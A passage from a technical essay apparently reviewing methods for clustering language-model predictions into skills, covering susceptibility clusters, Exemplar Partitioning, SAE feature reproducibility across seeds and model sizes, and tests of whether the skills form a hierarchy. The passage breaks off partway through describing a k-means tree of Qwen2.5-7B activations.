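| Average entropy of the tokens in a cluster | 1.23 | 0.94 |

Gordon and colleagues conclude that the shape of the loss matters and that the Gaussian version is in many ways inferior. They acknowledge that there is no clear measure of cluster quality, and more clusters don't necessarily mean a better method. Their examples are more convincing. With plain Gaussian noise, opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters, and the clusters of opening HTML brackets disappeared. Opening and closing a quotation are different tasks whatever the method, so a measure that can't distinguish them misses a real difference.

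The correlations describe the vectors and don't show how many tokens changed clusters. Gordon and colleagues have both clusterings of the same 780,000 tokens, so they could calculate an ARI for the tokens assigned to a cluster in both, but they don't report one.

Even with the original samples, the main direction would dominate the distances between tokens. The average squared distance between two random tokens is twice the total variance, so a direction with 71 per cent of the variance contributes 71 per cent of it. The subtraction that Gordon and colleagues make before clustering removes this direction, which can greatly change a token's neighbours. Suppose three tokens have these coordinates, with the common direction first and a more specific one second:

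- A: (10, 1)
- B: (4, 1)
- C: (10, −1)

Suppose point A is at a distance of 2 from point C and 6 from point B, and that A differs from B only in the first coordinate and from C only in the others. Removing the first coordinate puts A and B in the same place and leaves C 2 away, so A's nearest neighbour changes from C to B. Since the clustering algorithm links nearest neighbours, removing a coordinate can change the clusters even though the model hasn't changed.

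Removing the common direction is sensible if it only reflects how strongly the whole model responds to a token. But that strength could help distinguish a well-learned skill from a half-learned one, in which case removing it discards relevant information. Subtracting a common centre from activations, as Rumbelow does, can affect similarity just as much. Two activations at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the centre is at (10, 0), subtracting it changes the cosine to −1. Rumbelow notes that other distance measures would produce different regions, and leaves that comparison to future work.

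### How the regions change with depth

Using activations also means choosing a layer, because each layer has its own. The earlier counts for chat, mathematics and code came from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but Rumbelow also counted the regions at layers 4 and 20. At each layer, Rumbelow took the distance threshold and centre from a sample of the Pile and used the same values for all three kinds of text. The table gives the number of regions, with the number of activations processed in brackets.

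| Text | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 58 (26,897) | 73 (46,804) | 89 (80,144) |
| Mathematics | 50 (46,573) | 62 (75,530) | 54 (52,800) |
| Code | 44 (13,755) | 42 (40,586) | 42 (40,586) |

The number of regions for chat rose by about half between layers 4 and 20, while the number for code hardly changed. Chat therefore appears to need slightly more distinctions than code at layer 4, but twice as many at layer 20.

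Two features of the method make the trend for chat hard to interpret. Each layer has its own threshold, set at the 8th percentile of distances in the Pile sample. The counts therefore measure how varied chat is relative to the Pile at that layer, not how many distinctions the model makes in total. The runs also differ in length, and the chat run was three times as long at layer 20 as at layer 4. For both chat and mathematics, the largest count came from the longest run, although the figures for code show that more activations don't always produce more regions.

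Code has 42 regions at both layer 12 and layer 20, but the two partitions could be almost identical or completely different. Every token has an activation at every layer, so one could use Rumbelow's method to assign the same tokens to regions at both layers, then compare the partitions with ARI. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

Another of Rumbelow's experiments suggests that the regions do change between layers. It used the final activations of 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts in an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. From layer 20 to layer 24, the number of regions stayed between 193 and 261, but the share of harmful prompts in regions without any harmless ones varied between 76 and 99 per cent. The regions therefore mixed the two kinds of prompt much more at some layers than at others.

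### Meaning and mechanism

Most skill clustering methods try to group predictions by how the model makes them. A simpler approach is to group outputs by meaning, which doesn't require access to the model's internals. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) compared the two approaches and then combined them. They clustered different answers to the same question, so their results are only indirect evidence about clusters of tokens from a large body of text.

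They took 300 ambiguous questions and sampled 500 answers to each from Qwen3-8B, an openly released model with 8 billion parameters. They described every answer in two ways:

- For meaning, a separate language model turned the answer into a vector.
- For mechanism, they estimated how much each internal feature active on the question raised or lowered the model's scores for the tokens in the answer. The features came from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers while using only a few features at a time.

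Cho and colleagues first ran k-means on each description separately and measured the distortion, which is the average distance from an answer to the centre of its cluster. At one typical setting, clustering by meaning gave a distortion of 0.13 in meaning and 42.1 in mechanism, while clustering by mechanism gave 0.18 in meaning and 29.5 in mechanism. Each clustering was about 40 per cent worse than the other on the description it ignored. They also show that clusters can be well separated in one description and poorly separated in the other.

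Their combined method minimises

H + β [γ D_meaning + (1 − γ) D_mechanism]

where each D is a distortion and H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalises having many clusters. The researcher sets β, which controls the granularity, and γ, which controls the weight on meaning. The combined method had a lower weighted distortion than both versions of k-means in 94 per cent of settings.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of combining the two descriptions. At one setting, the combined method put nearly every answer in one cluster and had a mechanism distortion of 18.9, while k-means on mechanism alone divided the answers but had a distortion of 45.1. Dividing a cluster can't raise the lowest achievable distortion, so the difference must come from something other than how the answers are grouped. The likely cause is that the combined method uses medians as centres, which suit the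 absolute distances in this score, while k-means uses averages. Comparing the two k-means clusterings avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that meaning and mechanism favour different groups.

Even when γ is 0.5, which gives meaning and mechanism equal weight, mechanism has far more influence on the clusters because its distortions are often around 50 times larger.

For example, Cho and colleagues asked who sang "If god was one of us" and clustered the answers with γ at 0.5. The three coarsest clusters separated answers by style, such as whether the song title was in bold and whether the answer described a band in detail. Within each cluster, the answers named widely varying singers. Someone studying factual recall would want the answers separated by singer, but these clusters might suit someone studying how the model formats text.

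The team also tested whether the mechanisms they had identified affected the answers. For each cluster, they chose a central answer, strengthened or weakened the 5 or 10 features that mattered most for it, and measured how the model's scores for the answers in that cluster changed. The correlation between the strength of the intervention and the change in scores was 0.20 to 0.35 for clusters from the combined method, compared with −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. The effect is modest, but it suggests that clusters based only on meaning often mix answers that the model produces in different ways.

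### How often clusters match SAE features

Comparing different methods is a stricter test than rerunning one of them, and the available comparisons use SAE features. Gordon and colleagues found a matching feature for 259 of their 510 clusters, or 51 per cent. Rumbelow found a strong match for at most 20 per cent of regions. The two matching rules are very different, so the gap between these figures is weak evidence about which method is better.

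Gordon and colleagues sampled up to 30 predictions from each cluster and took a window of about 60 tokens around each. They counted a feature as unusually active if its activation on the predicted token was at least 0.1 and in roughly the top tenth for that window. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80 per cent of the sampled predictions.

This rule counts a match when the feature covers the cluster, even if the cluster covers only part of the feature. In their list, three clusters of "and" after a comma or list item all match the same feature, and the clusters of four-space and eight-space indentation in code both match another. These matches support the broad patterns but not the finer boundaries, since a single SAE feature appears to cover what the clustering algorithm splits into two or three clusters.

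They also checked whether each matched feature was active on predictions from 20 other clusters chosen at random. The rate was nearly always below 5 per cent, which rules out features that are active almost everywhere, but not features that detect a particular token. A feature that responds to every "and" would match any cluster of "and" and rarely be active on the others. Testing each feature on other uses of the same token would be a stricter check.

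The clusters came from Pythia-14M, but the SAEs came from Pythia-70M because none were available for the smaller model. The larger model may handle some patterns differently, which could hide real matches. A match shows that the pattern is recognisable in both models, but not that the smaller model represents it in the same way. SAE features also vary with the training seed, so SAEs are not a fixed standard.

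Rumbelow compared regions and SAE features from the same layer of the same model. For each region, Rumbelow ranked several hundred thousand tokens by how close their activations were to the region's representative direction, and kept the top 100. For each SAE feature, Rumbelow kept the 100 tokens that activated it most strongly. The match score, F1, is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total size of the two lists. A strong match needs a score above 0.5, which means at least 51 shared tokens when both lists are full.

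A strong match is very unlikely to be an accident. Two random lists of 100 from 300,000 tokens would share 0.03 tokens on average, and even the best match for a random list among the SAE's 16,384 features would typically share only about two. But the rule compares only the highest-scoring tokens, not where each region ends. Two methods could pick the same clearest examples of a skill and differ on most of the others. They could also pick mostly the same examples but rank different ones at the top, so Rumbelow warns that a low match rate doesn't show that either method misses concepts the other finds.

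The same feature can match a cluster under one rule and fail under another. Suppose an SAE feature is active on 300 uses of "and", and a cluster contains 100 of them. The feature covers the whole cluster, so it would pass a test like the one Gordon and colleagues used. Its F1 over all these tokens would be 2 × 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.5, which just misses Rumbelow's threshold.

Neither match rate is an ARI, and neither can be converted to or from one. ARI requires a partition, and SAE features don't form one because several can be active on the same token. A match rate also gives every cluster the same weight, whatever its size, and leaves out unmatched features. Gordon and colleagues searched 98,304 features across three layers, so their 259 matched clusters involve at most 0.3 per cent of them.

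### Comparing methods on the same tokens

Nobody appears to have clustered the same tokens in the same model by gradient, susceptibility and activation, and reported the ARI for each pair of methods. Pythia-70M would be convenient because Michaud and colleagues used it for QDG, Gordon and colleagues have computed its susceptibilities, and it already has SAEs. Researchers would mainly need to agree on a set of tokens and decide how to handle any that one method leaves out.

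Researchers comparing clusterings would also need to account for the predicted token, because many clusters from both QDG and susceptibilities contain predictions of only one token. Suppose two methods each separate 10,000 predictions into 200 groups of 50, one group per token, and then independently split every group in half at random. Their ARI would be about 0.49, even though they agree only on the token. To find out whether the methods agree about skills, researchers could calculate the ARI separately for each token's predictions, where it would average about 0 in this example.

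## Repeating the discovery with other random seeds and model sizes

Researchers choose the number of clusters, the similarity measure and the layer for a reason, but a random seed has no meaning. If a cluster disappears when only the seed changes, it was at least partly an accident. Researchers can repeat a clustering in four ways, and each tests something different:

- Cluster the same vectors with a new seed. This tests the clustering algorithm alone.
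- Draw new tokens from the same source. This tests whether the clusters hold for the text in general or only for one sample.
- Train the same kind of model again, with new initial values or a new data order. This tests whether the clusters depend on accidents of one training run.
- Use a smaller or larger model. This tests whether models of different sizes group predictions in similar ways.

The table lists the repetitions that researchers appear to have published.

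| What changes | QDG | Susceptibility clusters | Exemplar Partitioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering seed | None | None | Five data orders at three thresholds |
| Sample of tokens | None | None | Partly, along with the data order |
| Training run | None | Pictures from four runs, no agreement score | None |
| Model size or family | None | Six sizes of Pythia | Gemma and Llama |

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* also applies QDG to TinyStories-33M, but both the model and the text differ from those in the Pythia experiment, so this doesn't count as a repetition. Rerunning the clustering with a new seed would be the test of QDG that needs the least compute, because it could reuse the table of similarities, which is the slow part to compute.

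### New seeds for the clustering

Exemplar Partitioning depends on the order in which activations arrive. To measure the effect, Rumbelow shuffled the data and built five sets of regions at each of three thresholds, using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The comparison had three steps:

1. Average the members of each region, which gives the region a direction.
2. For each pair of sets, use the Hungarian algorithm to match regions one to one, so that the matched directions have the highest total cosine.
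3. Average each region's cosines with its partners in the other four sets. This average is the region's stability.

The distance threshold and the centre stayed the same throughout. However, because of the stopping rule, a different order can also change the amount of text.

Rumbelow's predictor of stability needs only one set of regions:

D = log₁₀(n c²)

Here n is the number of members and c is their coherence, the length of the average of their normalised activations. Coherence is 1 if all the members point in the same direction, and lower if they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has a D of 2.4, while one with 10 members and a coherence of 0.9 has a D of 0.9. D reflects the idea that an average is more reliable when it covers more members and they point in similar directions.

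| | 8th percentile | 4th percentile | 2nd percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of regions | 303 | 1,237 | 4,934 |
| Rank correlation of D with stability | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Same for size alone | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Same for coherence alone | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Average stability, top fifth by D | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Average stability, bottom fifth by D | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

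With a rank correlation of 0.68, D accounts for a little under half of the variation in the stability ranking. Most of that comes from size, and coherence adds only slightly. D is still useful because a researcher with a single set of regions can use it to set aside those least likely to reappear. The consistency across thresholds is also encouraging, since the finest sets have 16 times as many regions as the coarsest.

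It is harder to say whether 0.81, the rough average for the top fifth, is high. Random directions are too easy a baseline. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, so the best match for a random direction among 4,934 random candidates would have a cosine of only about 0.08. But all five sets cover the same kind of activations, and nearly every activation is within the threshold distance of some exemplar in each set. A region in one set will therefore usually have a close neighbour in another, even if the data have no natural groups.

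Clusters from different builds can have high matched cosines even if their borders are arbitrary. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle, and each build cuts the circle into ten equal arcs from a random starting point. The middle of each arc is then at most 18 degrees from the middle of its match in another build, and the average matched cosine is 0.98. Yet on average a quarter of the points fall outside the arc that matches their own.

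Random noise in the averages can't explain much of the disagreement between sets. For a region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5, averages from two independent samples have an expected cosine of 0.997. If such a region has a matched cosine of 0.8, the main reason must be that its borders have moved or the algorithm has matched it with a different region. Rumbelow acknowledges that border movement lowers the matched cosines, but gives no chance baseline for them. The average matched cosines also leave out any region without a partner, which happens when one set has more regions than another.

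The gap between the top and bottom fifths is more informative than either figure alone, but chance could contribute to it, because regions in crowded parts of activation space may have both more members and more close neighbours in other sets. A better baseline would be artificial activations with the same average and correlations between dimensions as the real ones, but no groups. Since every activation belongs to exactly one region, it would also be easy to report an ARI for each pair of sets.

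### Seeds in sparse autoencoders

There is much more evidence about the effect of seeds on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than on skill clusters. In both cases, we can ask whether an algorithm finds the same units each time it analyses the same model. But SAE features don't form partitions, and training an SAE involves more randomness than clustering a fixed set of vectors, because thousands of directions start at random values.

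Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their initial values differed. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched features between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

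By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent. When the team trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Training for longer increased the overlap, while adding features reduced it. If clustering behaves the same way, finer partitions will be harder to reproduce.

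Many of the features without a match were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation accurately predicted when it would be active. The most similar feature in the other SAE responded to letters inside longer words. A group of predictions can therefore make sense to a reader even if the method would not find it again. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features the model uses.

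Other teams have found very different amounts of overlap. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies how removing some of a model's parameters affects its features, reports a much lower overlap for Gemma 3 and Llama models. The table gives its figures for the intact models. All three studies require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

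| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Features with a match in another SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3 | 8 per activation dimension | 2.7% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Llama | 8 per activation dimension | 2.3% |

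The range probably depends more on the model, the layer, the size of the SAE and the length of training than on the different matching rules. Gerasimov and colleagues matched each feature to the most similar one in the other SAE, and found that requiring one-to-one matches made almost no difference. There is no single figure for how stable SAEs are, so one or two experiments would not settle how stable skill clusters are either.

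*How Pruning Reshapes Features* also found that the overall effect of pruning on the features was very consistent across seeds, even though few individual features reappeared. Similarly, the distribution of cluster sizes might be the same in every run while the members of the clusters changed.

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated how often features reappear by taking each feature of one SAE and counting how many of their other 95 SAEs contained a match. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. The remaining 38 per cent or so fell in between.

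The unstable features were active less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. They were also more likely to respond to superficial patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction worsened the language model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

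They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters. The share of stable features fell sharply, although some features still had convincing automatic explanations. Reproducibility is therefore better evidence for SAE features than the theory of k-means might suggest, since k-means can divide a continuum the same way every time. It is unclear whether a given skill clustering method behaves more like an SAE or like k-means.

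### Stable subspaces with unstable axes

A feature can fail to reappear even though the structure it belongs to is stable. Suppose that part of a model's activations always lies in a plane and spreads evenly in every direction within it. One SAE might describe this subspace with two features at right angles, and another might use the same pair turned by 45 degrees. The point (1, 1) is one unit along each of the first pair of axes, but about 1.41 units along a single axis of the second pair. Both SAEs describe the subspace exactly, but with different features.

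In this example, the cosine between an old axis and its closest new one is 0.71, which just passes a threshold of 0.7. The axes can differ more in higher dimensions. In a four-dimensional subspace, a similar rotation can give every new axis a cosine of either 0.5 or -0.5 with every old one. None of the features would pass the threshold and count as reappearing, even though the subspace had not changed.

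Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable features arise in this way. They found that the unstable features in each SAE effectively occupied 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable ones. A subspace fitted to the unstable features of one SAE also described those of another SAE well. This is weaker evidence of a shared subspace than a good fit to a plane would be, because a subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions contains, on average, 60 per cent of the squared length of a random vector.

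Their classifier provides stronger evidence. They trained it to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions alone, then applied it to other SAEs. It did almost as well there as on the original, with an F1 of around 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature as unstable. The unstable features therefore tend to appear in the same parts of activation space each time, even though the individual directions change.

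The team also reproduced the effect with artificial data. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing. This shows the proposed mechanism can cause instability, although the team notes that it may not explain all the unstable features in real models.

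A cluster might fail to reappear under a new seed even though both runs separate the same larger group of tokens from the rest. Suppose that 200 tokens form a round cloud, far from all the others, and that the algorithm divides it in half. One seed might cut the cloud from top to bottom and another from left to right. Each half then shares only about 50 of its 100 tokens with either half from the other run, so a researcher who checks the clusters one at a time will find that neither has reappeared. Merging the two halves within each run would give a perfect match.

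A researcher whose clusters don't reappear should therefore check whether groups of neighbouring clusters do. This check needs a baseline, because merging clusters can eventually make any two partitions agree. For example, a single cluster that contains every token would reappear in every run, whatever the model had learned.

### New training runs of the same model

A new training run is a harder test than a new clustering seed, because the model might learn different mechanisms. QDG had only one run of each Pythia model. *PolyPythias* (2025) has since added 45 runs, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It found that the models' performance, internal representations and training dynamics were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

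In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen studied ten seeds at each of the same five sizes, along with larger Pythia models, and found that language models go through consistent phases of behaviour during training. This makes it more plausible that different runs would produce similar clusters. But two models can behave alike even if their predictions cluster differently, and nobody appears to have compared skill clusters across these runs.

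Attention heads have no fixed order, so the third head in one run may correspond to the sixth in another, and a researcher can't compare the susceptibility vectors entry by entry. Comparing partitions avoids this problem and would be fairly simple. The researcher could cluster the same tokens separately for each model and calculate the ARI between the results. Ten seeds would provide 45 pairs of models at each size.

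The closest published comparison is visual. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied four training runs of a 3-million-parameter model with two layers and 16 attention heads. The runs differed in their initial values and the order of their training data. For each run, the team calculated the susceptibilities of many tokens and mapped them with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. They coloured the tokens by eight patterns, such as digits, spacing and word endings.

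The same patterns tended to appear in the same parts of all four maps, and the maps developed in similar ways during training. Wang and colleagues call the overall structure remarkably similar but note some differences. At least one known mechanism also seems to reappear, the induction circuit, which continues sequences that have appeared before. They cite earlier work that used susceptibilities to identify this circuit's attention heads across the four runs.

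The maps are weak evidence about finer clusters. In the main run, one direction accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and it mostly reflects a token's average susceptibility across all the heads. Much of the shared shape may come from this direction, which Gordon and colleagues remove before clustering. The researchers also defined the eight patterns themselves. Two models could both separate digits from spaces and still disagree about hundreds of smaller groups. UMAP can also distort distances, so the researchers relied only on large-scale features of the maps.

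### Clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues tested their clusters in larger models in two ways. First, they checked whether the tokens in each of the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M were also close together in five larger models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated new susceptibilities for the tokens, linked each token to its nearest neighbours, and measured the conductance of the original clusters (the share of a cluster's link weight that leads out of it). Conductance was significantly below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens scored about 1.

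This test avoids one source of bias. The search chose the clusters for their low conductance in Pythia-14M, so a low score in that model is expected. The search did not use the larger models, so a grouping that was only an accident of the small model should not have had low conductance in them.

However, a cluster can easily have a conductance below 1. An average cluster has 976 of the 780,000 tokens, so a random set of that size would have only about 0.13 per cent of its link weight inside and a conductance of 0.999. A cluster with a conductance of 0.95 would have 40 times as much weight inside, but 95 per cent of its link weight would still go to tokens outside it. Random sets are also drawn without regard to the predicted token, so sets drawn at random from predictions of the same token would be a stronger baseline.

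A cluster could also pass the test even if the larger model grouped its tokens differently. If the larger model split the cluster into two completely separate halves, the original cluster would still have a conductance of 0 and pass. If the model mixed the cluster evenly with another of the same size, and kept both apart from everything else, the conductance would be about 0.5, and the cluster would still pass.

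Gordon and colleagues also ran the whole search again on each larger model. It found fewer clusters than in Pythia-14M every time.

| Model | Clusters found | Components measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 510 | 32 |
| Pythia-31M | 358 | 56 |
| Pythia-70M | 254 | 56 |
| Pythia-160M | 311 | 158 |
| Pythia-410M | 241 | 410 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 249 | 410 |

Nearly all the clusters in the larger models were interpretable, but most of their patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. This seems to contradict the quantization hypothesis, because if every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model 100 times larger should have room for about 100 times as many quanta.

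The sample of tokens limits how many of these quanta could appear as clusters. Suppose each token depends on one quantum, and the frequencies of the quanta follow the power law predicted for language, with an exponent of −1.083. Then only the 1,700 or so most common quanta would have at least 20 examples, the minimum for a cluster, among 780,000 tokens. A larger model could learn many thousands of rarer quanta without adding any clusters. This could explain why the number of clusters doesn't rise, but not why it falls by half.

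Gordon and colleagues suggest three reasons for the fall. Sampling altered copies of a model is harder when the model has more parameters, distances are noisier when the vectors have more dimensions, and larger models respond to more patterns, which may blur the clusters together.

The number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M both have 56 measured components, but the count drops from 358 to 254. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, the number of components almost triples and the count goes up. Poor sampling is a more plausible explanation, because the team took only 400 samples from each model regardless of its size.

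They also changed the sampling setting that controls how strongly the samples favour low loss, using 3 for the smaller models and 10 for the two largest. Setting it to zero gives the plain Gaussian noise that nearly halved the number of clusters in Pythia-14M, so this setting can strongly affect the count.

The third explanation fits the quantization hypothesis best. If a larger model uses more skills for each prediction, more of its tokens are polygenic and fewer belong clearly to one cluster. But then the number of clusters would be a poor measure of the number of skills. Supporters who would have counted a rise in clusters as evidence for the hypothesis can't dismiss a fall just because skills might overlap more.

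I think the counts are weak evidence for or against the hypothesis until someone measures how much they vary for a single model. The search starts from random tokens, and the susceptibilities depend on random samples. Repeating both steps on Pythia-14M would show whether a difference such as 254 versus 311 is larger than the noise. Repeating them with more samples from Pythia-1.4B would show whether better sampling recovers the missing clusters.

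The persistence of the original clusters is better evidence. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* acknowledges that scaling might completely change what networks learn rather than add to it. That now looks less likely for the common patterns in Pythia-14M. But all these models learned from the same text, and Gordon and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of structure in the data that larger models also learn to respond to. Two models could respond to the same pattern through different mechanisms.

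### Matching regions across model families

Rumbelow compared models from two different companies, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their activations have different dimensions, so a direction in one model has no direct counterpart in the other. Rumbelow instead matched regions through the prompts that the two models had in common, which were the 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless ones from the comparison of layers:

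1. Take a region in Gemma and find the prompt that produced its exemplar.
2. Find the region in Llama that contains the same prompt.
3. Take the prompt that produced that region's exemplar, and find the region in Gemma that contains it.
4. Count a match if this is the region from step 1.

The comparison used the layer from each model that best separated harmful from harmless prompts. At these layers, Gemma had 37 regions that contained only harmful prompts, and 25 of them returned to themselves. To estimate how many would return by chance, Rumbelow randomly reassigned which Gemma prompt corresponded to which Llama prompt, keeping both sets of regions the same. Over 2,000 shuffles, an average of 2.89 regions returned, and the most in any shuffle was 11.

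This comparison with chance is much clearer than the one the matched cosines provide. The shuffles can pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, which makes a return less likely, but shuffling the harmful prompts only among themselves would raise the expected number of returns from about 3 to about 4, still far below 25. The increase is small because most chance returns occur when a shuffle pairs a Gemma exemplar with a Llama exemplar, and the route then always leads back to its starting point. Llama had 161 regions at this layer, so about 7 per cent of the prompts were exemplars.

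Two matched regions can have different members. Gemma's harmful regions averaged 31.5 prompts, while almost the same prompts formed 91 regions in Llama, averaging 12.9. If one Gemma region were split into three in Llama, the route could lead to any of the three and back again, so the Gemma region would count as matched. The two models may therefore have similar broad groups of requests but differ in how finely they divide them. An ARI or conditional entropy for the same 2,352 prompts would show how much of the disagreement is only finer splitting.

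The agreement also depended on whether the models had been instruction-tuned. Averaged over all pairs of layers, 19 per cent of Gemma's harmful regions returned to themselves before instruction tuning and 44 per cent afterwards. For all regions, the figure fell slightly, from 34.5 to 32.4 per cent. Instruction tuning seems to have made the two models more alike in how they group harmful requests, without making their regions more alike overall.

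## Whether the skills form a stable hierarchy

Clusters that change with K would be less of a problem if skills nested. A coarse clustering and a fine one could then both be right, as two levels of the same tree, and nobody would have to choose between one, three and seven clusters of quotation marks. However, researchers use the word "hierarchy" for three different relations between skills:

- **Nesting:** every narrow cluster lies inside a broader one, as predictions of months might lie inside a cluster of predictions of dates.
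- **Dependence:** a model cannot learn or use one skill without another.
- **Order of learning:** a model learns one skill before another.

Skills can be related by dependence, nesting or order of learning, and one of these relations can hold without the others. To close an HTML tag, a model has to recognise the tag that opened it, so closing depends on opening. But predictions of closing tags are not a subset of predictions of opening tags, so the two clusters don't nest. A model may also learn to predict full stops long before it learns to close tags, just because full stops are more common.

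### Why a tree of clusters proves little

An agglomerative algorithm, like the one Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT, builds coarse clusters by merging finer ones. A top-down algorithm starts with a few clusters and repeatedly splits them, never moving a token to another branch. Either way, every fine cluster lies inside a coarse one, even if the data are random numbers, so a tree of clusters is not evidence that skills nest.

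This problem has existed since the method was first used. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, and built a tree from its activations. The tree separated nouns from verbs, then divided the nouns into animate and inanimate. These groupings suggest that the network had learned something about grammar, but the algorithm would have produced a tree whatever the network had learned.

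Better evidence would come from clustering the tokens from scratch at each K and checking whether the fine clusters still lie inside the coarse ones. A simple containment score is

containment = (1/n) Σ_j max_i n_ij

where n is the number of tokens and n_ij is the number in both coarse cluster i and fine cluster j. It is the share of tokens that remain if each fine cluster keeps only the members from its main coarse cluster. Zappia and Oshlack (2018), in *Clustering trees*, use a closely related quantity, the in-proportion, to draw trees from separately computed partitions. In their trees a cluster can have several parents.

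In the earlier six-token example, partition B refines A and has a containment score of 1, while partition C cuts across A and scores 0.67. C's score is below the average of 0.8 that shuffling the tokens would give, because very small clusters score high even by chance. Subtracting this chance score and rescaling, as ARI does, gives 1 for B and −0.67 for C. The chance score is much lower at QDG's scale. It would be only about 0.09 for 800 random clusters compared with 400 equal ones, among 10,000 tokens.

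Even a containment score far above chance may not mean that the groups are real. If people's heights are spread evenly and an algorithm cuts them into ten equal bands and then, separately, into 15, the score is 0.83. With 20 bands instead of 15, it is 1.

Bands along a line have little room to cross, so this example may be too pessimistic for data with many dimensions. Zappia and Oshlack ran k-means on simulated data for every K from 1 to 8. When the data were noise or a single cluster, new clusters drew members from several old ones and many points switched branches. Data with real clusters produced clear branches. They found a similar pattern in measurements of 150 irises from three species. One group stayed intact at every K above 1, and the rest split cleanly in two at K = 3. From K = 4, clusters began to form from several branches, which suggests that the algorithm was splitting real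 groups.

*MCbiF* (Schindler and Barahona, 2025) proposes a stricter test that covers many partitions at once. The test links any two tokens that share a cluster at any K, then counts the separate pieces of the resulting network. If the partitions form a perfect hierarchy, there are exactly as many pieces as clusters in the coarsest partition. A and B give two pieces, as they should, but A and C give only one. The test can also reveal inconsistencies among three or more partitions that pairwise scores such as ARI and conditional entropy miss. But a single stray token can join two pieces, so I expect almost any real set of token clusters to fail. It is more useful to measure how badly they fail compared with data that have no groups.

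QDG would be a good candidate for these tests because the size curves in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* are based on partitions from a separate spectral clustering run at each K.

### Comparing two trees

The other approach is to build the tree twice, with a new seed, layer or model, and compare the results. The usual tool is the cophenetic correlation. For each pair of tokens i and j, let t_ij be the height in the tree at which they first join, meaning the distance between the two clusters whose merger brings them together. Let x_ij be their original distance, and let x̄ and t̄ be the averages over all pairs. Then

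c = Σ (x_ij − x̄)(t_ij − t̄) / √[Σ (x_ij − x̄)² × Σ (t_ij − t̄)²]

This measures how faithfully the tree preserves the distances. With the heights from a second tree in place of x_ij, it measures how well the two trees agree.

One clustering algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between them. If four tokens lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, it joins each close pair at a height of 1, then joins the two pairs at a height of 10. If the tokens lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 instead, three neighbouring pairs tie for the first merger, so the tree depends on an arbitrary choice. One possible tree joins 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, then merges the two pairs. Another joins 1 with 2 first, then adds the other two tokens one at a time.

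| Positions of the tokens | Correlation of the tree with the distances | Correlation between trees with ties broken differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10, 11 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.63 | −0.16 |

The evenly spaced tokens score as high as 0.63 because the algorithm built the tree from the same distances the score compares it with, so a reader who saw only that score might wrongly infer a moderate hierarchy. Comparing trees is more informative, because it shows that the same tokens can produce two trees with almost nothing in common.

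### A tree of Qwen activations

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly released model with about 7 billion parameters, shows what a tree can look like in a modern language model. The researcher took the activations at layer 20 for nearly 25 million tokens from the Pile, and used a random million of them to build the tree:

1. Subtract the average activation and scale each activation to the same length.
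2. Run k-means with K = 64.
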